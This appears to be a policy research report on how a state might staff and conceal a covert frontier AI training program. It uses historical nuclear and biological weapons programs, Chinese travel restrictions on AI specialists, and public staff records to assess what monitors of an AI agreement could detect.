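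The Soviet team also had a lot of foreign help. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied a bomb design, which the team copied for its first test in August 1949. A few hundred German specialists worked on purifying and enriching uranium, mostly in their own institutes and away from the weapon design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Kurchatov's team could probably have built a bomb without it, but the one they built was not the unaided work of home-trained staff.

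South Africa built six nuclear bombs with a very small team. According to *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, the secret program employed about 1,000 people in all and no more than 300 at any one time. Some of the country's nuclear engineers had trained in the United States, which cooperated with South Africa's civil nuclear program until 1976. South Africa chose the simplest type of bomb and developed its own enrichment process.

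The team could be small because thousands of other people mined, processed and enriched uranium in jobs that were not secret. A covert AI program could similarly rely on an open industry for software, power equipment and published methods. The National Academies think that even an experienced state working entirely in secret would need at least several hundred people to make bombs, a number between the middle and high staffing estimates for AI.

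The Soviet biological weapons program was far larger, and its staff were almost entirely trained at home. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons across several state bodies. Biopreparat had about 40,000 of them, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Outsiders can't check these totals because Russia still keeps the program's documents classified.

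Poor training at home held back the Soviet biological weapons program at first. Soviet leaders had spent decades backing Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and by the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with many contacts in the West, persuaded the leadership to fund genetic engineering by presenting it as a source of weapons. From 1984 the top priority of Biopreparat's institutes was to make germs such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics. In a little over ten years, the state had gone from not understanding a new science to trying to use it in weapons, with staff who had learned largely from foreign publications. China's AI engineers do not have a comparable gap in knowledge to close.

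### Hiring refugees and buying equipment

The United States recruited foreigners freely in the Second World War. European refugees filled many of the top scientific posts in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hans Bethe, from Germany, ran the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Enrico Fermi, from Italy, led the team that built the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942. American law had classed him as an enemy alien until October of that year. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Fermi, who naturalized in 1944, and the whole British team.

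By hiring foreigners, the Manhattan Project let in Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team and passed the bomb design to Moscow. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also gave secrets to the Soviet Union, were from New York. All three acted mainly out of political conviction, and a nationality check would have stopped only Fuchs.

Libya had the opposite problem, with equipment but almost nobody who could use it. Khan's network sold it centrifuges, parts and a bomb design from the 1990s on. Libya later told international inspectors that it had no one competent to evaluate the design. Foreign governments had helped to prolong this shortage of specialists, and from 1983 the United States barred Libyans from studying nuclear subjects at its universities. Libya gave up the program in December 2003 without having produced any bomb material. A Gulf state with many chips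 and no pretraining specialists would be in a similar position, except that it could start from a downloaded open model.

Successful programs usually relied on a core of nationals trained abroad. In India, for example, Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear program, had a Cambridge doctorate, and Raja Ramanna, who led the team behind the 1974 test, had one from London. But for many of these states, foreign training was the only kind available. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that developing countries rarely had universities with advanced experimental programs. The Soviet Union did have them, and it relied much less on nationals trained abroad.

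### The missing physics papers

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet army, looked through recent foreign journals and found no articles on nuclear topics. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts how he concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He was right. American physicists had agreed among themselves to hold back papers on fission (the splitting of atoms), and the Manhattan Project later hired many of the people who would have written more.

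Before Flerov noticed the missing papers, Soviet intelligence had already reported British and American work on an atomic bomb, shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg. Soviet scientists and intelligence reports together prompted Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, according to archive notes on a letter from Kurchatov to Beria. Flerov's observation corroborated the earlier intelligence, and it took a specialist to make it, since another officer with the same journals would have noticed nothing. The Soviet state used his expertise this way again in 1945, when he traveled to Germany on a mission to investigate the German bomb project, according to the Nuclear Museum.

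A halt in publishing would be a better clue to a secret AI program in China than in the United States. A monitor would notice if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot stopped issuing technical reports, but leading American companies publish little anyway, so a secret project at one of them would hardly change its published output. A Chinese company might also stop publishing for commercial reasons, as OpenAI largely did with its strongest models.

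Outsiders do not seem to have learned much from the silence of China's nuclear scientists. Deng dropped out of public life in 1958, and Wang worked under the name Wang Jing for 17 years from 1961. The National Academies report that Chinese secrecy still limited American intelligence to photographs from aircraft and satellites. An alias could hide Wang's current work, but any foreign physicist who had read his papers already knew his abilities.

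### Photographs, purchases and defectors

The National Academies found that in every known case American intelligence learned of a foreign nuclear weapons program well before the state had a bomb. Much of the evidence came from photographs, which showed China's main production plants before any of them operated and Israel's reactor at Dimona while it was under construction. Satellites detected steam from a North Korean reactor's cooling tower. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington.

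Photographs were a less reliable guide to timing. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese nuclear test in October 1964, but they underestimated its capacity and thought it was three years from operating. The uranium for that test came from Lanzhou.

Purchases gave other programs away. In the late 1940s American analysts traced orders for very pure calcium, which Soviet factories needed to make uranium metal, to a chemical works in eastern Germany. In 1978 a British member of parliament asked about a sale to Pakistan of electrical equipment suited to running centrifuges, and Britain then restricted such exports. In October 2003 American and European officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya.

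Iraq evaded both kinds of monitoring for years. International inspectors visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the nuclear material Iraq declared, and engineers developed the magnet method elsewhere on the same site. Iraq ordered the iron cores for the magnets from Europe in a rough form that did not arouse suspicion and finished them at home. Most of the other parts were items that any research laboratory could buy. Foreign experts had also dismissed the method as obsolete.

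During the 1991 Gulf War, American planners thought Iraq's main plant at Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. That May, while the first United Nations inspectors were in the country, an Iraqi electrical engineer defected and described a huge magnet project. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) argued that the project would have stayed secret without this "chance defector".

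Inspectors then photographed about 100 trucks carrying the equipment away, and Iraqi security men fired at them. In September they found the program's purchasing and personnel records in central Baghdad, across the street from their own hotels. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a senior weapons official, defected, and Iraq handed over another 500,000 pages of documents.

The National Academies count Iraq as a success for American intelligence because suspicion dated from the late 1970s, but Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors there, call the failure to foresee the magnet method a major intelligence error. An inspector enforcing an AI agreement would need to find the specific building, which is much harder than suspecting a country in general.

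Defectors did even more to expose the Soviet biological weapons program, although there was an earlier physical clue. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The program he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992.

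Zilinskas notes that no newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994. Even these senior defectors knew only part of the story, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the top leadership made decisions about the program. Security officers had also given the scientists a reason to stay loyal by telling them that the United States was secretly doing the same work.

### What came of watching scientists

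Dutch officials had the best chance to stop a program by watching one person. They suspected Khan by 1975, and his employer moved him away from centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him before he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs that December. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to act so that it could follow Khan's contacts.

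Another clue came from CERN. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1979 visit by an Iraqi engineer who asked detailed questions about an unusual magnet. Andre Gsponer, a physicist on the same experiment, heard about the visit and inferred that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium with magnets. He says he warned about Iraq in a 1980 paper but could not interest anyone. If he was right, Iraq's interest began three years earlier than its scientists later told inspectors. This is Gsponer's own account, and the engineer received only public information. The 2008 paper also concludes that Western governments found Iraq's program useful and let it continue, which is much harder to show than a missed warning.

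Watching famous scientists could also mislead observers. After the war, Time repeated reports that Stalin had told Kapitsa to build whatever he needed for atomic research, and that 34 German scientists were helping with the bomb. Kurchatov, who was less famous abroad, was running the project. A monitor who follows the most cited AI researchers could similarly overlook the person running a secret program.

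Jaffar did not need to hide. He held public posts in Iraq's atomic energy commission and at a nuclear center that inspectors visited. A foreign agency with a complete file on him would have seen a physicist in an ordinary physics job, without learning what he did at work.

Tracking scientists was most useful when an intelligence service recruited one as a source. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, held a doctorate from the University of Tennessee and secretly worked for the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and his evidence helped Washington force Taiwan to close its nuclear weapons program. Studying abroad makes scientists easier for foreign intelligence services to recruit as well as to identify.

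### How AI differs

An AI program would leave fewer physical traces than most nuclear programs, though more than a small centrifuge plant. The National Academies estimate that a reactor able to make ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, which satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant with a similar output draws only about 300 kilowatts and fits in an ordinary industrial building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which is over 30 times the centrifuge plant's power use and a twenty-fifth of the reactor's heat output.

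Power use alone would not identify a secret AI program, because data centers are common and look much alike, while reactors have a distinctive shape. Nuclear work also sheds particles. Inspectors in Iran found traces of highly enriched uranium by wiping surfaces at a centrifuge facility. Chips leave no residue that would show an inspector which model they had trained.

A finished AI model is even easier to hide. The National Academies expect informants to be more useful for finding secret production than for finding hidden stocks of bombs, because production takes many more people. A trained model is like a stockpile, since it is a set of files that a small crew can run. A leak from the technical staff is therefore most likely before training ends, while the team is largest.

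AI knowledge also spreads more openly than nuclear weapons knowledge did. Khan had to take centrifuge designs from a secret workplace, and the Soviet Union needed spies to get a tested bomb design. Much of what a frontier AI team needs is in published papers and free software. In this respect, AI is closer to Iraq's magnetic uranium enrichment, which drew on published research, than to its centrifuge program, which relied on foreign experts. A home-trained team could therefore probably get further today than the weapons record suggests, except in large training runs, where experience still matters more than reading.

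The disappearance of AI experts would also be easier to notice than Deng's was. Most of China's bomb scientists already worked for the state, which could move them without explaining anything to an employer, whereas the leading AI engineers work for companies that would want an explanation. But if engineers did the secret work at their usual company and office, there would be no absence to notice. Iraq hid its bomb work behind a civil nuclear program, and a large AI company could provide the same cover if an agreement still allowed smaller models.

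A secret AI program would also be easier to hide because it would be smaller. Iraq's program and the Soviet biological weapons program each employed more than 10,000 people when defectors exposed them, while estimates for an AI program range from 60 to 1,000. South Africa's bomb program, the closest in size, is not known to have been exposed by an insider. But that is only one case, and South Africa's neighbors and the great powers had suspected the program for 16 years before the country admitted to it.

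### Programs that nobody found

The National Academies' finding about "every known case" leaves out any state that built weapons without foreign intelligence noticing and then kept quiet about them or dismantled them. Large programs are also easier to find than small ones, so the staff totals in the table are probably higher, on average, than those of all the secret programs that have existed.

Probably few nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered. Making the material is hard to hide, and most states that build a bomb eventually test it or let rivals know they have it. The National Academies say that the United States had early signs of programs that Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea later abandoned. But a program could still escape confirmation. If South Africa's government had dismantled its six bombs and said nothing, outsiders would have known about a suspicious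 test site and an enrichment plant but had no proof that the bombs had existed.

More biological programs may be missing from the record, since germs grow in ordinary laboratory equipment. United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq for four years before the government admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. A covert AI program would be hard to detect in some of the same ways, because its buildings would look ordinary, its staff would hold civilian jobs and its product would fit on a few disks. But it would also need thousands of scarce chips, which suppliers and governments count, and this makes it more like a nuclear program. The history of nuclear programs is therefore the better guide if nearly all chips have a known owner, and that of biological programs if many do not.

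## Do travel bans and limits on foreign contact hide a program or reveal it?

China now controls the foreign travel of some of its leading AI specialists, as the Soviet Union once did with Pyotr Kapitsa. In September 2026, China extended the controls to some of the specialists' families. Such limits keep foreign agencies away from the people most likely to know about a covert program, but they may also show which people the state most wants to keep.

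### China's measures since 2025

Only one of the Chinese measures is a published law. The evidence for the others comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

| Date | Measure | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | Officials advise AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Administrative pressure | Unnamed sources, one newspaper |
| From March 2025 | DeepSeek staff give up passports | Employer's practice, perhaps at official request | Unnamed sources, accounts differ on dates |
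| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus cannot leave China | Unpublished orders against individuals | Unnamed sources, more than one newspaper |
| By May 2026 | Selected private-sector staff need approval to go abroad | Administrative requirement, no published rule | Unnamed sources, one news agency |
| September 15, 2026 | New exit and entry regulation takes effect | Law | Published text |
| By September 28, 2026 | Some executives' spouses and children need approval | Administrative requirement, no published rule | Unnamed sources, the same news agency |

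The Wall Street Journal reported the 2025 advice. According to its sources, officials feared that travelers would reveal how far Chinese AI had come, or that the United States would have one of them arrested as a bargaining chip. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at America's request in 2018.

The passport reports are less clear. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first controls at DeepSeek to early 2026 and describes senior researchers at other companies handing their passports to their employers. The two reports may describe different stages of the same practice. State-owned companies have long held their executives' passports, but the government does not usually restrict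 travel by private companies' staff.

*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, reports that government agencies told certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before traveling abroad. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their plans. The agencies reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

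Four months later Bloomberg reported that the agencies had begun to include relatives. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The sources didn't know whether this applied to the family of everyone on the list, but they expected the list to grow. Two of them said agencies had already notified several specialists, according to InternetUA's account of the same story, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

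Many outlets repeated these stories, including Nusca (2026) in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, but that doesn't confirm them. Bloomberg's account is probably right in outline, because it fits what China has done for years with nuclear scientists and prominent academics. Nobody outside the government has published a written order, a list of names or a rough count, so the controls could cover 50 people or 1,000.

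### What the law allows

The regulation is easier to assess. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on June 29, 2026, and Premier Li Qiang signed it as Order 841 on July 22, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). It has 19 articles. Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

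- The person has served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. This ban has the same length, counted from the person's return.
- The person has violated export controls, technology-trade rules or similar regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another department may then refuse exit, and the article sets no time limit.

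Article 6 requires officials to give a banned person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. So someone on a secret project could first hear of a ban at the airport. Article 3 lets border officials ask travelers for documents and electronic data about why they are traveling, and makes whoever wrote an invitation responsible for its accuracy. A researcher invited to a foreign conference might have to show the correspondence.

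Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the regulation reaches. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that it creates no general system of exit permits and that officials cannot hold someone just because of an occupation or employer. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from the Japanese export-control organization CISTEC, reads the regulation more broadly, treating Article 4 as a clear legal basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no particular export rule.

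The wording supports Song and Guan, because the technology clause requires a violation. The disagreement has little practical effect, though, since the state already had the broader power. The National People's Congress's *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets a State Council department stop any citizen from leaving if it believes they may endanger national security and interests. China could have kept an AI engineer from leaving on that basis since July 2013.

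The new regulation isn't the source of the approval lists. It punishes violations, while the lists reportedly cover people who have done nothing wrong, and Article 4 doesn't mention relatives. The state could enforce the lists through the 2012 law, but it could also rely on the fact that few founders would defy a government agency. A company can control an engineer's travel more simply by holding their passport. Song and Guan explain that when an organization keeps an official's travel documents, the matter is internal, and border officers act only if a competent authority has imposed a formal ban. The same presumably applies to engineers, although an engineer without a passport can't fly abroad even if there is no formal ban.

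Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from cases as they arise (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Chong saw the detention of Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June as a reminder that China could stop a wide range of people from leaving. The US government says the detention is improper, and China says Min Zin is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

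### The Manus case

The Manus case is the best-documented use of exit limits in AI, though it was unrelated to any secret laboratory. Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for a user. The Beijing company Butterfly Effect released it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. Meta bought the business for $2 billion in December.

Chinese officials then investigated the sale. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that they had barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27 a government office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. In August, 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed another Financial Times report that regulators planned to lift the travel ban and had promised not to interfere with Manus once it separated from Meta.

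They apparently kept their word. A source told a Singapore newspaper in October that the limits on both men were gone and that Xiao had recently traveled between China and Singapore (Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026)). Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported that the company still had more than 100 staff in Singapore as of December.

China used the exit limits as leverage over a sale and dropped them when it got what it wanted. It probably would not have let Xiao return to Singapore if he had known about a covert program. The two founders were also not obvious recruits for one, because early versions of Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the company had not needed to pretrain a frontier model. A foreign analyst who took the March ban as a sign of secret work would have been wrong.

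### The United States, Russia and Iran

Since 2017, a government-wide US directive has also required people with access to classified information to report foreign trips in advance, often for approval, along with close or continuing contacts with foreigners. Around four million people were eligible for such access in 2019, so a foreign agency would learn almost nothing from knowing that one of them had to report a holiday. The same rule would reveal more at an AI company, where most engineers travel freely. An engineer there who suddenly had to ask permission would probably have joined a secret project, though not necessarily an AI one.

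American rules have also cut foreign expertise out of China's chip industry. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents, to get a license before supporting advanced chipmaking at certain Chinese sites. The Wall Street Journal found that at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens at the time, and they had to choose between their jobs and their legal standing in the United States. The rule doesn't restrict travel, and because it is public it exposes no secret project. But it drove Americans out and made Chinese chip companies rely more on their own nationals, whom foreign governments find harder to question.

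Russia has punished foreign contact after the fact. A 2019 science ministry order told institutes to report meetings with foreigners five days ahead and to have at least two Russian researchers present, but a new minister withdrew it the following year. In 2022 and 2023 the security services arrested three senior scientists from a single Novosibirsk institute on treason charges. The institute studies hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). A court sentenced one of the scientists, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years in May 2024. Colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the scientists' foreign papers and talks for secrets beforehand.

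Those arrests were much more specific than a general travel rule, since they pointed to one institute and one subject. But they revealed little about Russia's weapons, because President Putin had already announced hypersonic missiles in 2018. They may reflect the security services' search for traitors more than the value of what the scientists knew.

In Iran, a refusal of contact helped to identify an important person. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist in the defense ministry, about a research center he had run, and Iran refused. In March 2007 the United Nations Security Council put him on a sanctions list and gave the refusal as part of its reason. Inspectors already knew enough to ask for him by name, so the refusal confirmed an existing suspicion. Assassins killed him in 2020, in an attack that Iran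 and most outside observers attributed to Israel. The killing gave other states another reason to keep their experts at home.

### What a monitor loses

The clearest effect of travel limits is to make defection harder, since a trip abroad gives a scientist a chance to leave. Vladimir Pasechnik, whose evidence exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program, contacted the British during a trip to Paris in 1989. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States, where officials said he had provided information about Iran's program. He later returned to Iran, which executed him in 2016.

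Travel limits also make it harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit researchers. An intelligence officer can meet an AI researcher at a conference in Vancouver or Singapore with little danger to either of them, while a meeting in Hangzhou is far riskier. If leading researchers stop going abroad, foreign colleagues lose the ordinary conversations in which they learn who has changed jobs or stopped discussing a subject.

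Controls on families strengthen this effect. A traveler whose spouse and children are at home has a strong reason to return, and the new requirement lets officials keep a family from traveling together. It would also obstruct verification interviews, which work best when witnesses feel safe. When the Security Council toughened inspections in Iraq in 2002, it allowed inspectors to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, because the government could punish relatives who stayed behind. Inspectors had not held any such interviews when the war began four months later.

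People on China's list need approval to travel but aren't barred from it, so some presumably still do. Surrendering a passport also doesn't hide a researcher foreigners already know about, such as an engineer who has been named as an author on DeepSeek's papers since 2024.

### What a monitor could learn

If agencies really choose people by their importance, China's list is a ranking of its own AI talent by officials who can see inside the companies. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it would learn which engineers matter most, including some who don't stand out in papers and citations. Without the list, the service could identify some of the people on it by noting who stops appearing at conferences, but it would make many mistakes, because Chinese authors also miss conferences when they can't get visas or can't afford to go.

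How much the list would help find a particular project depends on how long the list is. Eight leading Chinese laboratories have roughly 1,090 technical staff by the earlier estimate, and the middle staffing figure for a covert program includes 50 experienced people. This example assumes that all 50 come from those laboratories and are on the list.

| People on the list | Chance that any one of them is in the program |
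| --- | --- |
| 50 | Certain |
| 150 | 1 in 3 |
| 300 | 1 in 6 |
| All 1,090 | 1 in 22 |

In the last case, the list is useless for this purpose, because an agency could do just as well picking laboratory staff at random. China seems to be in between, with a selective list that officials plan to lengthen. Each addition would make the list a weaker clue to any one project.

The list is an even weaker clue to whether a covert program exists, because China has several ordinary reasons to keep AI specialists at home. One is poaching. Beijing objected to the Manus deal because a company that began in China was taking technology and talent abroad, and American companies have offered AI researchers very large sums to change employers. Another is protecting trade secrets. Asia Times (2026) interprets the September regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries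 under export control. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that Trivium, a consultancy, also called it a sign of how serious China is about preventing "the transfer of key tech and technical knowledge".

Companies also have legal reasons to restrict travel and foreign contact. Song and Guan advise them to include foreign trips in their export-control procedures, limit what core technical staff may discuss abroad, and ask whether a conversation could count as an export of controlled technology. They say AI, chips, biomedicine, aerospace and quantum technology need special care. A cautious company could restrict its engineers' travel because of this advice, without any instruction from the state, and companies in all these fields may do so at the same time.

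A simple calculation suggests that travel restrictions are weak evidence of a covert program. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is running one, and that China would certainly restrict travel if it were and would have an 80 percent chance of doing so if it weren't. Seeing the restrictions should then raise the agency's estimate only to about 12 percent. The 80 percent is a guess, but a much lower figure would be hard to defend, because China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, academics and state executives, and its officials had just watched Meta buy Manus.

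The evidence that the restrictions hide a secret program is weak. Officials choose individuals, keep the list secret and have begun to include families, which would suit a program that depended on a few dozen people. But the restricted people at Alibaba and DeepSeek work for companies that publish models and sell services, and the reported targets include startup founders, who could not easily disappear without explanation. China also has no agreement to breach, so its only reason to hide a program today would be to surprise its rivals.

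Some new restrictions would be stronger evidence of a secret program than the current controls. If officials barred a group of engineers at different companies from meeting foreigners even inside China, neither poaching nor fear of arrest abroad would easily explain it. Tighter controls on pretraining specialists would also be stronger evidence if they came after an agreement halted frontier training, because the specialists and their companies' unpublished methods for large training runs would have lost much of their commercial value. The state would then have fewer innocent reasons to offer, though it could still say that it was protecting military secrets or stopping other countries from hiring people who could help them cheat.

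### The cost of keeping people in

Travel controls could shrink the talent pool they are meant to protect. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early, before they are important enough for the list. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, whose Carnegie study counted where top researchers work, told a Chinese-language newspaper in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

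Travel bans may deter returnees more than others, because returnees already have a life elsewhere. About 300 published researchers might return to China from America over six years. If the prospect of losing their freedom to travel put off half of them, China would lose about 150.

There is no sign of such a loss yet, but the controls on private companies are too recent to have affected much of the data. Limited evidence from Manus suggests the opposite. Xiao said the company, which was recruiting for jobs in Beijing, received more than 1,000 applications in one day after releasing a new version in September. News of the founders' exit ban had come out months earlier. Applicants to a fashionable startup may not be typical, though, and few of them could expect to become important enough for the state to restrict them.

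The loss of talent would also be slow. Students who decide in 2027 to do their doctorates abroad would not have joined a pretraining team until the 2030s. A covert program that needed results within a year or two would draw on experienced engineers, and the controls make it harder for them to leave.

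## Could the staff be people whom foreign observers do not know?

A monitor would learn little from author lists and travel restrictions about a covert program staffed by people whom nobody abroad had connected with frontier AI. China has many such people, and they could fill most of a program's jobs. But few of them seem to have managed a large training run, because people who do that work tend to become known.

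### What outsiders can see

The author list of a model report is usually the best single source for identifying staff, since it ties a name to a particular model and date. It is less useful for learning what each person did. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 80 people behind China Telecom's models in alphabetical order, without their jobs. Some of the names, such as Lei Li and Jie Zhang, are too common to identify anyone. The list does show that the team included people from the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, so at least a few staff of a defense-linked university now have a public link to a large model.

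Private groups have already turned such lists into directories. LLMPeople, a small public website, has a profile of each researcher that gives the number of model reports naming them and sometimes mentions code they have posted. In *Forget the Leaderboard*, the newsletter Tech Buzz China (2026) introduced a free atlas that traces careers at ten Chinese frontier laboratories from university to current team. An intelligence agency could presumably build a better directory.

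Other records fill in parts of a career. Patent applications name their inventors and are usually published 18 months after filing. Professional profiles can reveal the employer of someone who has never written a paper, and public code shows what a person can do. Conference programs and visa applications show where someone was on a given date, though they will cover fewer Chinese researchers now that some need approval to travel. Theses name the student's supervisor and subject, but Chinese ones have been harder to get from abroad since 2023, when CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to its dissertations.

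Job advertisements don't identify the people hired, but they show what a company is building. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies and reports that DeepSeek was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese postings asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 at American laboratories. If postings that give no figure are left out, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 and the American average stays at 5.5. CSET suggests that Chinese employers may instead find experienced people through personal contacts, referrals and universities. If so, a monitor relying on advertisements would miss the hires it cares about most.

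The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyzes scientific papers as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. Of the eight proposals for an AI agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance but only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

### Who is easiest to find

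The table ranks five groups from most to least visible. The ranking is a judgment, and individuals will differ.

| Group | What foreign observers can usually find | Experience of large training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior authors and team leaders | Papers, biographies, interviews, press reports when they change jobs | The most |
| Junior authors of model reports | A name and an employer, often a university | Some, often in one stage of the work |
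| Engineers who never publish | Perhaps a professional profile or some public code | Varies, and can be high in cluster software |
| New graduates | A thesis and a university record, with no link to frontier AI | None |
| Staff of closed institutes | Often only the name of the institute | Little public sign of any |

More experienced researchers are usually more visible. In the Hoover Institution data, DeepSeek's Key Team has a median of 1,200 citations, against 681 for all the authors. Companies also compete hardest for experienced staff, and the Chinese press follows this competition closely. 钛媒体's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙*, a November article on a Chinese business news site, counts more than 100 moves by core AI staff at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

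People can gain experience before foreign observers know of them, however. *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes how ByteDance built Seed, its model team. Before 2023 the company's language group had about 100 people, of whom about ten worked on large language models. Seed now has about 1,000 staff. Most of them must have learned to work on large models within the past four years, and for a time each of them knew the work but had not yet appeared in a report or a news story. That period is often short. One engineer who joined ByteDance from university in 2021 was helping to lead its video model five years later, and had become one of the best-known young researchers in Chinese AI.

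Infrastructure engineers are the most important exception, since their experience is scarce and they have little reason to write papers, but the press still reports on some of them. TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026) reported that Tencent had recruited infrastructure and training-system engineers as well as researchers. In August, 陈 and 高's *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. It named the two people who would lead the work and said where they had studied and when they had joined. One of them had previously run the company's machine learning platform, which is an infrastructure job.

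Laboratories that publish little are the other exception. At American companies that issue no contributor lists, outsiders depend on what employees write about themselves. ByteDance falls in between, since it publishes papers but had kept its overall approach private. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), a Seed manager, Zhu Wenjia, publicly explained the team's technical thinking on December 3, 2026, the first time its management had done so systematically since Seed began in 2023. LLMPeople lists 422 people at Seed, so if the headcount of 1,000 is right, 58 percent of the team is missing from the site.

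That 58 percent is a rough guide. The site lists some people under two companies, perhaps because they changed jobs or because it merged two people with the same name. Seed also works on speech, robotics and biology, so many of the missing people have probably never worked on large language models. A foreign agency may also have files on people who don't appear on a public website.

### An estimate for China

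No source gives the number of people in China who have trained large models. The earlier estimate of 1,090 technical staff came from author lists, so it left out people who are not listed as authors, and this section is about them. The estimate below starts from headcounts instead.

A person is "unlisted" if no public source abroad connects them with large-model work. A person is "available" if the state could put them on a secret program, which excludes anyone who would refuse, fail a security check or have an employer who can't spare them.

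| Step | Share kept | People left | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of ten frontier laboratories | | 4,200 | About 1,000 at Seed; the other nine assumed to match the 356 authors of DeepSeek's papers |
| Have worked on a large training run or very large cluster | 25% | 1,050 | Assumption |
| Are Chinese nationals | 95% | 1,000 | Assumption, based on conference authors in China |
| Are unlisted abroad | 25% | 250 | Assumption |
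| Are available | 50% | 125 | Assumption |

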